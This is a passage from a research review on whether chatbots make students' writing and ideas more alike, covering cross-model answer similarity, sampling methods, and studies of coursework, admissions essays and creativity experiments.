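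These similarities are less dramatic than they look. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains to be explained, but much less than the comparison with unrelated text implies.

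Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, a limitation noted in the re-analysis. People asked for a metaphor about time might choose the river just as often as the models did. Wenger and Kenett's study compared models with people, so it is better evidence that models are less varied, while *Artificial Hivemind* better represents what people ask chatbots to do. The problem seems to persist in newer models. In the re-analysis, 15 of them had an average similarity of 0.805 between answers to the same request, close to the original result.

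Different companies' models most likely resemble each other because the companies build them from similar material. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to shared sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and to similar model designs, training goals and tuning methods. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says that commercial models have all been trained on the entire internet with the same goal. Developers also train models on other models' output, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident, when they collect web pages that contain chatbot text. The training examples for Olmo 3's chat version included answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so students who use Olmo to avoid OpenAI are still using a model trained partly on OpenAI's output.

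None of these studies tested whether otherwise identical models would give different answers if trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details secret.

### The same question from every student

Students in a class start from the same assignment, and many probably paste the question straight into the chatbot. In the re-analysis of *Artificial Hivemind*, two answers that express different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7 if they respond to the same request, while answers to unrelated requests average 0.11. Much of this similarity comes from the shared topic, which is harmless and would show up in unaided essays too.

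Rewording the request makes answers only a little more varied. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrases of a request still produced answers with identical phrases. In the re-analysis, models were told to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say. Among answers that had one clear idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly tested prompts designed to get models away from obvious solutions. Individual ideas became more novel, but different companies' models still converged, mostly on digital technology.

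A student who supplies her own material, like the applicant with the bakery story, changes the request far more than one who asks for "a creative essay". Researchers know little about how often students do this, because they have mostly sent models fixed prompts instead of collecting requests from real classes. Similar requests are therefore an obvious cause of similar text, but the size of their effect is unknown.

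### Why more randomness helps little

Developers can make a model's output more random with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often. In the car-ban example, where typicality bias cubed the probabilities of three arguments, a temperature of 3 would exactly restore the original probabilities if it acted on whole arguments rather than individual tokens.

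But raising the temperature affects every token. An essay might have one or two places where a different token would lead to a new argument, and hundreds where it would only spoil a sentence. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. In an essay of 400 tokens, the chance of at least one such token rises from 33% to 98%. The essay becomes incoherent at a temperature well below the one needed for bus drivers to make up a fifth of the answers again.

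Experiments partly support this. Padmakumar and He's writers produced more similar essays with InstructGPT even though the researchers had chosen settings that favoured variety. Yun and colleagues found that answers remained similar at high temperatures. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 combined with min-p, a method that keeps the text coherent by excluding tokens far less likely than the top candidate. Very close matches became rarer, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the re-analysis found no good evidence that min-p increases variety. In any case, students using ordinary chatbot apps usually can't change the temperature.

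### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler way to get more variety, which they call verbalized sampling. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with an estimate of its probability. They argue that a tuned model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but when asked for several with probabilities, it tends to give a typical spread of jokes, which is closer to what the base model learned.

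An ordinary request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" kept producing stories in which a woman called Elara has vanished, leaving a man called Liam beside a cold half of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song. It increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes.

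The method also shows how much variety survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of one model, Tulu 3, continue poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After preference tuning, ordinary requests scored 10.8%, about a quarter of the original, while verbalized sampling scored around 30%, or two thirds. Most of the missing variety was therefore still in the model, but ordinary requests didn't bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that changes in how people use a finished model can't fully solve the problem. The two findings are compatible, since verbalized sampling still fell a third short of the base model's score. Karouzos and colleagues also found that switching off the model's reasoning restored almost no diversity.

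The probabilities may not matter much. Human raters scored pairs of jokes for dissimilarity from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 for requests for five jokes, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities for poems and stories, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse. With or without the probabilities, a student who asks for several angles on car bans will see more of what the model can produce than one who asks for an essay.

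### Teaching materials from the same models

Chatbots can also affect students who never use them, because teachers use the same models to prepare lesson plans, exercises and feedback. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared exercises and feedback from six models with 1,477 maths problems from an American school curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays. After excluding unusable items, such as unsolvable problems, they measured similarity in wording and meaning. They used another model to classify what each item asks the student to do, and its labels agreed with human ones in 88% to 96% of a sample.

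The models' materials were on average 51% more alike than the human ones, measured by embedding similarity. They also gave students fewer kinds of work. About 49% of the curriculum's problems required computation, compared with 81% of the models'. Less than 1% of the models' problems involved explaining a mistake in someone's reasoning, and less than 1% involved matching an equation to its graph. In the essay feedback, 25% of the teachers' comments contained direct corrections, compared with 56% of the models'. The models' comments rarely prompted students to connect ideas across an essay or to judge their own writing.

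The maths comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the curriculum's designers wrote for a sequence of lessons and had good reason to avoid repeating themselves, while each model wrote its problems one at a time from the same summary of a whole unit. A teacher could also ask a model for a problem about someone's mistake. The feedback comparison is fairer because the teachers and the models responded to the same essays.

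Verbalized sampling removed some of the similarity, but mostly on the surface. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced maths problems whose embeddings were as varied as those of the human problems (an average similarity of 0.342, against 0.347). But across the models, requests designed to increase variety made the numbers and vocabulary more varied while only reducing the share of computation problems from 81% to 64%, and the rarest kinds stayed almost as rare. Training two smaller models on the curriculum's own problems didn't help either, and 96% of their problems still asked students to compute or construct something, such as a graph.

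The effect on students' writing is still a guess, because Tan and colleagues examined the comments, not the essays students wrote after reading them. A class whose feedback consists mainly of corrections may hand in essays with fewer errors but the same arguments.

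## Whether students' wording and style are converging

Since 2022, students' prose has become more like that of chatbots. There is less evidence on whether students have also come to write more like one another.

Style is whatever could change in a text without changing its point, such as word choice, sentence structure and tone. It carries signs of who is writing. A teacher can often guess which of her students wrote an unsigned essay, and a program can infer a surprising amount about a stranger. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admissions essays in which simple counts of words and punctuation accounted for 44% of the variation in applicants' scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. *Digital accents, homogeneity-by-design, and the evolving social science of written language* compares these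 signs of identity to accents in speech. Readers can use them to help students or to treat them unfairly. A tutor may notice from a student's writing that something is wrong, while an examiner may mark down a student who sounds poor. Neither could do so if everyone wrote in the same style.

### The 880,000-text study

The largest study of stylistic convergence is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The paper reports three studies of seven datasets. The researchers first tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts month by month from 2018. They scored each text on five measures of complexity, including the type-token ratio and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much the scores varied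 each month.

After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three kinds of writing. Only the news articles had a sharp drop at the launch, although Scimex's summary for journalists, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), describes the decline that way. The decline was gradual among Reddit stories, while among abstracts it began before ChatGPT and then sped up. The researchers also used a detector to estimate how much of the writing came from AI. These estimates helped predict later variance among the stories and abstracts, but not among the news articles. The timing fits chatbots having narrowed people's style, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

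The controlled part of the study is more convincing. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them, using neutral requests such as "rephrase" or "improve clarity". They report that this reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Of the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text in their main table, the variance fell significantly in ten, fell insignificantly in one, and rose by 23% in the one where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Several of the five measures of complexity also depend on a text's length, so the variance may have fallen partly because the rewrites made the texts more similar in length.

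The rewrites largely kept the content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and four of the researchers who compared 20 pairs by eye found almost no differences in meaning. This is good evidence that the texts kept their gist, but weaker evidence that the arguments kept all their qualifications, since losing one might barely change the embedding.

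Only one of the seven datasets is student writing. It contains 2,348 essays, about 0.3% of all the texts, mostly by first-year psychology students at two American universities who wrote down their thoughts as they came. Sourati and colleagues used these essays to test whether rewriting hides the author's personality, not to calculate the figure of 21% to 50%.

For that test, they trained programs on the original essays to predict whether each student was high or low in traits such as extraversion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the programs scored 0.658 on the originals and 0.602 on the rewrites, compared with 0.514 for guessing. So the programs did only a little better than guessing on the originals, and rewriting cut that advantage by about two fifths. Rewriting speeches from the US Congress also made the speakers' age, politics and gender harder to infer. But the researchers trained the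 programs only on original texts, so the scores may have fallen partly because the rewrites were unfamiliar. A program trained on rewritten essays might recover some of the lost information.

In the third study, rewriting affected individual cues unevenly. More neurotic students used more words for negative emotions, and this correlation was as strong after rewriting (0.199) as before (0.190). The link between openness and long words disappeared. The paper also lists the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, but that correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance, so counting lost links overstates the damage.

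### Students' coursework

The Warwick study of psychology reports, *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, covers real coursework from 2016 to 2025, which the University of Warwick puts at 17 million words. The trend before ChatGPT did not predict the rise in formality after 2022. The tone also grew more positive, whatever the topic and whether or not the student's results were statistically significant. Grades and examiners' feedback stayed stable. When the researchers had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, the rewrites resembled the later reports in both style and tone.

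Words that ChatGPT was known for, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common until 2024 and then dropped sharply in 2025. The researchers suspect that students had begun removing these giveaways, a kind of avoidance that Mezeklieva (2026) studies as a form of language change in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*. Newer models may also use "delve" less. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that students had stopped using chatbots.

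In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. They trained a program on 66 features of grammar and style to distinguish three kinds of text: student reports from 2021 and 2022, published articles by statisticians, and academic prose by four language models. It identified over 99% of new examples correctly. They then divided each report into fifths and calculated how likely each part was to be student writing from before ChatGPT. The table gives the average probability, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how much the reports differed.

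| Part of the report | 2021–22 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth (introduction) | 32.6% (44.4) | 26.9% (42.3) |
| Second fifth (data) | 91.5% (26.9) | 85.6% (33.8) |
| Third fifth (methods) | 97.2% (15.4) | 93.5% (23.9) |
| Fourth fifth (results) | 94.3% (22.3) | 87.5% (31.8) |
| Last fifth (discussion) | 75.2% (40.9) | 61.0% (47.2) |

The introduction and discussion changed most in relative terms, perhaps because students are least sure how to write them. Across whole reports, words grew longer and present participles such as "highlighting" became much more common, each by about 0.9 of the earlier standard deviation. Uses of "enhance" rose from 14 to 122, and uses of "underscore" rose from none to 35, including one that described a model's significance as "underscored by an F-test".

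The reports also became more like the statisticians' articles, though probably by accident. Students took up features typical of language models, while some of the experts' habits, such as using "is" as the main verb, became rarer in their reports. Few reports read entirely like a model's text. The model texts were continuations of journal articles, so the study can't show how close the reports came to what a chatbot would write for this assignment.

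Both studies show a change in the average student's style, but neither directly compares the variety within each cohort. Variety can grow while the average shifts. Suppose students who write alone average 4.5 letters per word, with a variance of 0.04 between students, while those who use a chatbot average 5 letters, with a variance of 0.01. If half the class uses a chatbot, the variance across the class rises from 0.04 to 0.0875, because the class now contains two groups with different averages. It falls below 0.04 only once about nine in ten students use the chatbot, and reaches 0.01 when all of them do.

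The Carnegie Mellon reports may be in the middle of this process. The standard deviation rose in four of the five parts, so by this measure the reports had become less alike. The rise is partly arithmetic, since probabilities close to 100% have little room to differ. Still, a class's reports can move clearly towards chatbot style without yet becoming more uniform.

### Admissions essays

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* comes closer to measuring convergence, but between groups of students. It covers 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school in the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles, and compares applicants who had a fee waiver, which indicates financial need, with those who didn't. In 2020, applicants with waivers used shorter words and wrote simpler prose on average. By 2024 the two groups' averages were nearly the same, mainly because applicants with waivers had changed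 more. The gap between rejected applicants and the rest closed similarly, with rejected applicants changing more.

The gaps had started to close before ChatGPT, and the evidence that they closed faster afterwards comes from a single admissions cycle, 2023–24. Among the 2024 essays with some sign of chatbot use, applicants with waivers used words of the same average length as other applicants, but their vocabulary was still less varied, with an MTLD of 90.9 against 95.8.

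To estimate chatbot use, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as an applicant and answer the same essay questions. They compared its wording with that of essays written before ChatGPT, then gave each essay in the 2024 cycle a score from 0 (indistinguishable from the human essays) to 1. The average was 0.102 for applicants with waivers and 0.080 for the others. About 40% of each group scored zero. The researchers classed scores above 0.13 as high use, and 22.7% of applicants with waivers and 18.7% of the others were in that range.

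Applicants with higher scores were less likely to succeed, counting a place on the waiting list as a success. The researchers compared applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds. At a score of 0.13, the odds of success were about 11% lower than at zero for applicants without a waiver, and about 22% lower for those with one.

This doesn't establish that using a chatbot harmed anyone's chances. Essays from before ChatGPT had average scores of 0.03 to 0.05, so a low score may only mean that an applicant's own phrasing is conventional, and admissions officers may have been rejecting conventional essays all along. If the same score also predicted rejection in 2021, chatbots could hardly be the reason. The researchers make no causal claim. They note that admission trends for the two groups had already diverged in 2022, probably because of pandemic-era rules that made test scores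 optional. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which could have affected the groups differently. The data also come from only one school.

### Whose style the writing moves towards

If students' styles converge, some students will have to change more than others. Alvero and colleagues compared about 26,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with essays that applicants had written before ChatGPT. The applicants were 35,789 Latino applicants to the University of California and 10,619 applicants to a private university's engineering school. The researchers counted 76 features of each text, such as verbs, pronouns and words about family. They then found the human essay most similar to each generated one, and used the generated essay's style to predict what kind of neighbourhood its "author" would come from.

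The generated essays varied less than the human ones. They were most similar to essays by applicants who had college-educated parents and lived in areas where people have more friends from higher social classes. The evidence on gender is less consistent. The models wrote more like men on the features that most separated men from women, but this tended to reverse among the public university's applicants and in comparisons that used many features together. The Neuroscience News headline *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* gives privilege and gender equal weight, but the finding about privilege is much better supported.

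Even the privileged applicants don't write much like a chatbot. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by eight models with those of 30,000 applicants. The average similarity was about 0.89 between human essays, whatever the applicants' sex or ethnicity, about 0.86 between human and generated essays, and about 0.95 between generated essays. The models have a distinct style, and privileged students start out somewhat closer to it.

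Telling a model who the writer is barely helped. Lee and colleagues gave the models each applicant's sex, ethnicity, home town and parents' education, and the models inserted these facts into the same kind of essay. GPT-4o, for instance, had an Asian applicant from Lexington, South Carolina, feel "like a bridge between two cultures". A student can't recover her own style by describing herself to a chatbot, though the researchers didn't test whether giving it samples of her writing would work.

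The best evidence that a model can shift people's writing towards another group's style comes from an experiment presented at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers. The study, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), had 60 participants in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

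Agarwal and colleagues studied Indians and Americans who wrote essays with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions often suited a Western writer, with pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. The model supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans', and the Indians also altered suggestions in slightly more of their texts. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Even those who wrote about their own food and festivals began to describe them as an outsider might.

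Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of causation than any comparison between years. But the researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which reflect topic as well as style. When an Indian writer accepts the suggestion "pizza" in place of "biryani", her essay becomes more American in content even if its style doesn't change. The participants were also paid online workers writing at least 50 words about trivial matters. Students with a grade at stake might reject more suggestions, or accept more because they sound correct.

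### Other explanations

The pandemic disrupted schooling and admissions just before ChatGPT appeared, and it probably contributed to the convergence in admissions essays, which was already under way in 2022. It is a poor explanation for the changes in coursework, because the style of the Warwick reports, which go back to 2016, departed from its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release, not in 2020. A delayed effect is possible, since students who entered university in 2024 had spent part of secondary school in lockdown, but lost schooling is unlikely to have led them to use longer words and to write phrases such as "underscores the complexity of".

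Grammar checkers were common long before 2022, and simple corrections wouldn't make a report's tone more positive. But products such as Grammarly now include language models that rewrite whole passages. In the experiment by Sourati and colleagues, asking for the best syntax and grammar reduced the variance in five of six cases. A student who thinks she is only checking her grammar may therefore get much the same rewrite as one who asks a chatbot for help.

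Changes to assignments can't explain the Carnegie Mellon results, because students in every semester wrote up the same project and chose from the same four datasets. Colando and colleagues also describe a study by Leppänen and colleagues of 3,582 people taking a free online course about AI ethics. The essay questions stayed the same, but after ChatGPT's release the answers grew longer and used "delve", "foster" and "crucial" more often.

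Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Students now read a great deal of chatbot prose, in search results, feedback and each other's work, and may pick up its style without asking a chatbot to write anything. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, notes that there is good evidence for priming, people's tendency to reuse language they have just encountered. Sourati and colleagues suggest that imitation may be changing the style of news writing. The similarity between the Warwick reports and GPT's rewrites doesn't show whether students used a chatbot or imitated one, because a student who had absorbed the style might produce the same features.

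Some evidence suggests that students are submitting chatbot text rather than absorbing its style. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) reports that a detector classed 8.5% of essays in a course's first homework as likely AI-generated and 40.3% in the thirteenth, although the course encouraged students to write unaided. People rarely change their style that much in a few months. But detectors make mistakes, and these students read AI feedback on their essays throughout the course, which gave them an unusual amount of chatbot prose to imitate. The Carnegie Mellon reports also suggest that students submitted chatbot text, since a student who had absorbed a new style would presumably use it in the methods section as well as the discussion, though a methods section leaves less room for style.

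Handwritten exams could help separate the two explanations. If students' exam essays have also become more formal and positive since 2022, many students have learned to write like a chatbot. If only their coursework has changed, chatbots are probably writing it.

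## Whether ideas converge behind more varied wording

A set of essays can use a wider range of words than before while covering fewer ideas, just as students whose prose sounds like a chatbot's may still have different things to say. Teachers would find the narrower range of ideas hard to notice, because assisted work often seems better. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 21 comparisons involving 2,798 people. Those with AI help scored somewhat higher for creativity (effect size 0.27). The benefit went mainly to laypeople (0.65), while academics and business people gained nothing measurable. For creative writing alone, the average gain was close to zero (0.05).

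### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story on a set topic, such as an adventure at sea. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short idea for a story, and others could ask for up to five. Those who received ideas still had to write the story themselves.

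Other participants then rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might turn the story into a book. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with access to GPT-4's ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another, measured with embeddings. Having five ideas instead of one made little difference to this similarity. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the tool but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

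This experiment matters for education because it resembles a use of chatbots that many people consider harmless. Winthrop writes in *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity* (2026) that students and teachers often tell her a chatbot is fine for brainstorming as long as the student does the writing. She disagrees, and the experiment gives her some support. Writing every sentence yourself protects your wording better than it protects your ideas. However, the writers had no personal stake in a story about the sea, and a student writing about her own life has more of her own material to draw on.

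Brainstorming experiments show a similar pattern. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a study by Anderson and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. Inoshita and colleagues report that each ChatGPT user in such an experiment also produced more ideas. If thirty students each list five angles on car bans instead of three, each has reason to feel more inventive, even if they all add the same two.

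### Essays by 372,793 college applicants

Moon and colleagues looked for this pattern in high-stakes writing, the personal statements that applicants send to American universities. In four natural experiments, they compared statements sent before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the words became more varied, but the ideas among an essay's sentences became less varied, and whole essays differed less from one another.

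Only the last of these changes is homogenisation in the sense of different people's work becoming more alike. Less variety among the sentences within an essay may be an improvement. For example, an applicant who writes only about her grandmother's bakery will score lower for variety than one who wanders from the bakery to a football injury and a trip to Peru.

The richer vocabulary is consistent with the evidence that students' style is converging, since the essays may all use the same richer vocabulary. Inoshita and colleagues cite research suggesting that post-training encourages this pattern, because tuning a model to follow instructions made its vocabulary more varied but narrowed its range of sentence structures and meanings.

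Moon and colleagues trace the pattern to a weaker link between words and ideas. In people's own writing, a wider vocabulary tends to go with a wider range of ideas. For example, an applicant who describes both the bakery and her uncle's bankruptcy needs words for yeast and creditors. In chatbot writing, this link was weaker or even reversed. A chatbot can use four words for one idea, crediting the same applicant with "resilience", "tenacity", "grit" and "perseverance".

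Readers still seem to take varied wording as a sign of creativity. Raters judged the later essays to be more creative, and the increase in word variety statistically explained this, outweighing the loss of conceptual diversity. The same happened when raters considered many essays together, which might have made repeated ideas easier to notice. According to a column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, word variety was the best predictor of experts' creativity ratings, and an AI model trained on those ratings also gave higher ratings to more varied wording. The AI result adds little, because a model trained to imitate the experts should reproduce this pattern.

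It's less certain that the vocabulary itself impressed the raters, because essays with more varied words may also have smoother transitions and fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by replacing only the fancier words with plain ones and asking for new ratings. Some experienced readers have been harder to impress, such as Sanibel Chai, a college-essay tutor quoted in Fortune (2023), who tried ChatGPT and thought it failed worst at self-reflection. But unlike most admissions officers, she knew that a chatbot had written the essays.

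To test whether AI can cause the pattern, Moon and colleagues ran three controlled experiments. In the ones To Vima describes, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both the revised and the new essays had more varied words but less varied ideas, and were less distinct from the rest. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones, presumably because the students had already supplied the material. AI can therefore cause the whole pattern, even when it is revising a student's own essay.

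### How much the applicants' essays changed

The abstract of the applicant study gives the directions of these changes but not their sizes, and in a sample this large even very small changes can be statistically significant. The first version of the study, *Impersonal Statements*, covered 83,160 applicants. If half of them had applied before ChatGPT, a difference of about 0.014 standard deviations in the variety of an essay's words would have been statistically significant, though too small for an admissions officer to notice.

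Yet the average change could be small even if chatbot users' essays changed a lot, because the later essays include those of applicants who used no chatbot. *Impersonal Statements* notes that the universities explicitly prohibited AI use, so the users had good reason to hide it.

The pattern held as the data grew. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* reports that the study expanded from 83,160 applicants to more than 160,000 essays and then to 372,793 applicants to four universities. In the first version, the researchers called the combination of richer words and narrower ideas counterintuitive, while in the latest they treat it as a hypothesis they had registered in advance. The data they added later are therefore a fairer test than the data in which they first noticed the pattern.

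Winthrop's summary that the later essays lacked truly creative ideas goes too far, because a pool of essays can contain fewer distinct ideas even if each idea would seem creative to someone who had read no other essays.

### The Supreme Court ruling

Applicants had other reasons to change what they wrote. *Impersonal Statements* reports checks that ruled out earlier trends and the pandemic, but neither check covers the US Supreme Court's ruling of June 2023. The ruling stopped universities from considering race as such but still let them consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. Scholastic's *Should A.I. Write Your College Essays?* reports that some colleges hoped to rely more on essay questions about upbringing, identity and community. Times Higher Education's *Does the US college essay still have value?* treats the ruling and AI as reshaping applications at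 the same time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about a month before many application deadlines, so few applicants can have relied on it that winter. The next admissions cycle was the first in which large numbers could do so, and also the first after the ruling. A comparison of essays from before and after ChatGPT therefore includes the effects of both ChatGPT and the ruling.

The ruling could also have narrowed the ideas even if no applicant used a chatbot. One applicant who would once have written about chess and another who would have written about repairing bicycles might now both write about growing up between two cultures, since the essay is now the only place where a university can take that into account. Applicants from racial minorities had the strongest reason to change topic in this way, and *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* reports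 particularly large shifts among racial and linguistic minorities.

But the ruling gave applicants no obvious reason to use more varied words, and the controlled experiments reproduced the full pattern without any change in the law. New essay questions probably don't explain much of the pattern either. Many universities receive the main personal statement through the Common Application, a shared online form, which kept its prompts for that essay in 2023–24. The new questions about identity mostly appeared in the shorter essays that individual colleges require. The ruling probably contributed to the narrowing of ideas, especially among minority applicants, but it doesn't account for the change in wording.

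Even if chatbots caused all of the larger shift among minority applicants, they may not affect those applicants' writing more strongly than other people's. Applicants who speak another language at home may use chatbots more, for help with their English. Or they may use them as much as others do but start with more unusual essays, which have further to move towards the typical one. A university that wanted to protect these applicants' voices would need to know which explanation is right.

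British applications could help to separate the effect of the ruling from that of ChatGPT. British applicants gained access to ChatGPT at the same time as American applicants, but the American ruling didn't apply to them. If their personal statements narrowed just as much in 2023–24, the ruling can't be the main cause.

### How large the effect is across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Each study compared how similar ideas, texts or images were among people who used generative AI and among people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which the researchers describe as small. They found no sign that the result depends on journals favouring studies that detect an effect.

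An effect of 0.334 means that, if one assisted and one unassisted text were picked at random, the assisted text would be more typical of its group than the unassisted text is of its own about 59% of the time, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%. A teacher comparing two essays could learn almost nothing from that difference, but it might matter across a whole country's school-leavers.

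According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), the narrowing was strongest when people had to generate ideas within constraints, such as ways to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. The researchers suspect that people rely more on a chatbot's predictable suggestions when they have a defined problem. They also found a small effect when comparing real essays and artworks from before and after generative AI became common, and tentative signs that some narrowing lasts after people stop using it.

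An essay on whether cities should ban cars is more like the transport task than the paperclip one, so the average may understate the effect on such essays. Essays can also become more alike in a way that a count of ideas would not show, if more students decline to take a side. In a user study, Abdulhai and colleagues found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. If ten of fifty essays would have been neutral without a chatbot, about seventeen would be neutral with one.

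Holzner and colleagues estimated a much larger effect, −0.863. The figure is negative because they measured diversity instead of similarity. The table gives both estimates as losses of diversity.

| | De Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of diversity | 0.334 | 0.863 |
| Studies | 19 | 4 |
| Separate effect sizes | 61 | 6 |
| Chance that a random assisted text is more typical of its group than a random unassisted one | 59% | 73% |
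| Search covered work up to | early 2026 | May 2025 |

Much of the gap probably comes from which studies the reviewers included. One of Holzner and colleagues' six results differed sharply from the others, and without it the estimate falls to 0.656. They also included *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, which compares people with 60 models writing by themselves. It doesn't show what happens when people write with a model's help, and models' own writing is usually much less varied than people's. This study may be the outlier, because it is one of the academic samples, which had the largest losses.

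Their search could also have missed studies with small effects, because it required a word such as "creativity" or "idea" in the title. The studies they used don't include Padmakumar and He's essay experiment, which found a slight narrowing and has "content diversity" in its title.

Differences in measurement can also inflate an effect size, because it is the difference between averages divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose a chatbot raises the average similarity between essays by 0.02. If the similarities of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.2. If the researchers first average each essay's similarity to all the others, the standard deviation might fall to 0.03, and the same change would give an effect size of 0.67. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports five comparisons of human ideas with ideas from models alone. The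 human ideas were more varied in all five, but the effect sizes ranged from 0.38 to 5.54.

The six results in Holzner and colleagues' estimate also vary widely, and chance does not explain about 94% of that variation. By the standard formula, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 2.5 and a gain of 0.8. According to a footnote, there were too few studies to analyse diversity at all, but that note may be left over from an earlier draft. The estimate of 0.334 is the better guide because it draws on far more evidence, though it also averages over quite different tasks.

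### Experiments that found more variety

An online experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues had the opposite result. Its 844 participants read example ideas, then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Some saw only examples from earlier participants, while others saw sets in which a few or many came from ChatGPT. Seeing many of ChatGPT's ideas didn't make people's own ideas more creative, but it made the group's ideas more diverse, and that diversity grew faster. Seeing only a few had no such effect. Holzner and colleagues include this experiment only in their comparison of human and AI creativity, so it doesn't affect their estimate for diversity.

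The comparison group explains much of the difference. In the story experiment, the unaided writers had only their own ideas, whereas everyone in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues read examples first. Examples can constrain people's later thinking, an effect psychologists call fixation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer think chatbots narrow ideas in a similar way. In the Ashkinaze experiment, participants' ideas became examples for later participants, so a popular idea could keep circulating, while ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the chain. The experiment suggests that reading ChatGPT's ideas can narrow people's thinking less than reading one another's does, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's ideas are better for variety than having no examples. For a class that discusses the question before writing, though, other students' ideas may be the right comparison.

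The task was also open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found less narrowing in tasks of that kind. Participants only read ChatGPT's ideas and didn't ask it to develop or write anything, so its influence ended early. Students who ask ChatGPT for an outline and then a draft give it many more chances to steer them back to the usual points.

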